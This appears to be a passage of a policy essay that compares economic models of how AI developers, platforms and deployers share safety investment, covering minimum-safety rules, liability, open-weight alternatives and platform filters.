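*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models safety directly, with one developer and at least two competing firms. The developer first decides how much safety data to train on, then bargains with each firm over the access fee. The firms then add their own safety data and, finally, decide how much to produce.

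A firm's cost for each unit it produces is

*c* = *a* + *b* / (*k* + *n*^ρ)^β

Here *n* is the developer's safety data and *k* is the firm's. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, reduces the developer's contribution because general data suits the firm's task less well. The value of β determines how quickly accidents fall as data increases. The penalty for having too little data is *b*, and *a* is the cost that remains however much data the companies use.

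Each firm has a target, *k*ₘ, for the total, and adds whatever the developer has not supplied: *k* = max(0, *k*ₘ − *n*^ρ). For example, if the target is 100 and the developer's data is worth 60, the firm adds 40. If the developer's contribution falls to 30, the firm adds 70.

The developer's safety work helps all the firms, but the developer recovers only part of the benefit through its fees, so it may spend less than would be best for the industry as a whole. The firms tend to spend more than would maximise the industry's total profit, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from its competitors.

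Tsoy then adds minimum safety levels. In the illustration, a minimum of 80 for the finished product changes nothing, because firms already reach 100. A minimum of 120 makes each firm add 60 instead of 40. If the law instead requires the developer to supply 80, each firm cuts its share to 20 and the total stays at 100. That requirement can still be worthwhile, because one developer can do work that every firm would otherwise repeat. Very strict rules could make firms stop using the model or drive the developer out of the market.

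Dividing existing liability between the developer and the firms has no effect on safety in this model, because the developer recovers its share through higher fees. Adding new liability increases safety spending if the accidents are mostly preventable; otherwise, it mainly reduces profits and leaves less to spend on safety.

An open-weight alternative lowers the fee a firm will pay but doesn't change safety spending if the firm stays with the developer. Firms that use the open-weight model generally end up with less safety, because they lose the developer's shared contribution.

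These results apply to everyday errors, such as bad advice from a travel agency's chatbot. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and assumes that firms bear the cost of accidents and that regulators enforce the rules perfectly.

### When a weak rule makes products less safe

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) finds that a weak rule on firms leads the developer to cut its own safety work so much that overall safety falls. Neither Tsoy nor Qian and colleagues find this. In the simplest version of Laufer and colleagues' model, the developer brings a product to a certain level of safety, and one firm then raises that level. They share revenue that increases with the final level, and each pays a cost equal to the square of its own contribution.

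The table gives an example in which final safety of 1 brings in revenue of 1 and the two companies always split revenue equally.

| Rule | Developer adds | Firm adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Product must reach 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Product must reach 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |
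| Developer must reach 0.50 and product 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Without a rule, the firm adds 0.25 regardless of what the developer does, so the developer has a reason to contribute. With a minimum of 0.40, the developer can contribute nothing and leave the firm to reach 0.40 alone. The firm still makes a small profit, so it complies. The developer earns half of 0.40, or 0.20, slightly more than the 0.19 it earns without the rule.

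In this example, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 has this effect. A lower minimum changes nothing, and a higher one increases safety, though the firm does nearly all the safety work. Rules for both companies can make both better off, because each can count on the other's contribution.

Tsoy attributes the different result to the earlier model's simpler costs and its lack of competition and detailed bargaining. Much of the difference comes from how the firms behave. In Tsoy's model, they have a fixed safety target and make up whatever the developer leaves out, whereas in the earlier model the firm adds a fixed amount. Real deployers probably include both kinds. A bank with a testing team may keep working until its chatbot is safe enough, while a small clinic may spend two weeks on testing whichever model it chooses.

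In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer compares regulating only deployers to making restaurants inspect every ingredient while requiring nothing of their suppliers. He adds that the model does not measure the effect of any existing law. The EU's rules already place duties on both developers and downstream providers, so they are closer to the last row of the table than to the second. However, the high-risk rules have been delayed, so for now the developers' side is much more complete.

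### Adding a platform with its own filter

All three models omit the platform between the developer and the firms, but a platform can also contribute to safety. Suppose a product needs 100 units of safety, with the developer supplying 50, the platform's filter 30 and the clinic 20. If the platform turns its filter off by default, a clinic with a fixed target should raise its contribution to 50, but it can do so only if it learns of the change. Otherwise the total falls to 70. Each company in the models sees what the earlier ones did, but this is often untrue in real chains, especially those with a router.

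A platform also takes a share of what the developer gains from each firm. Suppose that share is 16%, similar to the 16 cents per dollar that Reuters calculated for Anthropic's partners in 2025. In Tsoy's model with ρ = 0.5, the developer would then buy about 29% less safety data, and its contribution would fall from 60 to about 50. Safety would not fall, because firms would make up the difference, but each would have to repeat work the developer could have done once.

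Stricter filters also block more harmless questions, a drawback missing from Tsoy's model, in which extra safety data never makes a product less useful. A platform that loses customers over wrong refusals has a reason to loosen its filter even if the law makes it pay for some accidents. The contributions of separate filters also do not simply add up, because two filters may miss the same requests.

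Offering a model through several routes may limit the backfire effect. If a developer trains its model less carefully because one platform has a filter, that same model also reaches customers through platforms that have no filter by default. If accidents on those platforms hurt the developer's reputation, it has to train for the least protected route. This applies less to safeguards outside the model, such as the developer's own classifiers, which it can run on some routes and not others.

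### Developers, platforms or deployers

Large developers are the natural target for rules about trained-in behaviour and dangerous capabilities, because there are few of them and a better-trained model helps every customer. But developers often cannot see how customers use their models on other companies' clouds, and they have little control over open-weight models after release. A law that made them responsible for every use would probably lead them to demand that more prompts be stored and to approve fewer customers.

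Deployers know the most about how the model will be used. Only the clinic knows that its nurse is on call at night and that its patients ask about missed tablets. But there are many deployers, and many are too small to test a model thoroughly or negotiate with a supplier. If the law put every duty on deployers, the clinic would be legally responsible for a filter it cannot see.

Cloud platforms and routers can check customers' identities, compare requests and stop an attack in progress. A legal duty on large platforms would cover much of the spending on AI with few inspections. It could also lead them to block more harmless requests to protect themselves, and a heavy duty on routers might push some customers towards covert resellers.

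Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, favour dividing duties according to each company's knowledge, its contribution to the risk and its ability to prevent harm. The organisation that uses the AI would remain primarily responsible. They point out that a risk can arise from how several companies' technologies interact, so there may be no single company that can foresee it. Microsoft, which is both a cloud platform and a developer, funded the research, but the proposal would not obviously benefit it, since regulation would extend to suppliers that now largely leave compliance to their customers.

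Dividing duties this way is difficult in practice because regulators must first find out who controlled what. After a harmful answer, the clinic might blame the platform's filter, the platform might blame the router for dropping a setting, and the router might have kept no record. Requiring each company to record the settings it applied, and to warn customers before loosening them, would cost much less than making one company responsible for everything. The warning would also give the clinic a chance to add its own filter before a patient received a dangerous answer.
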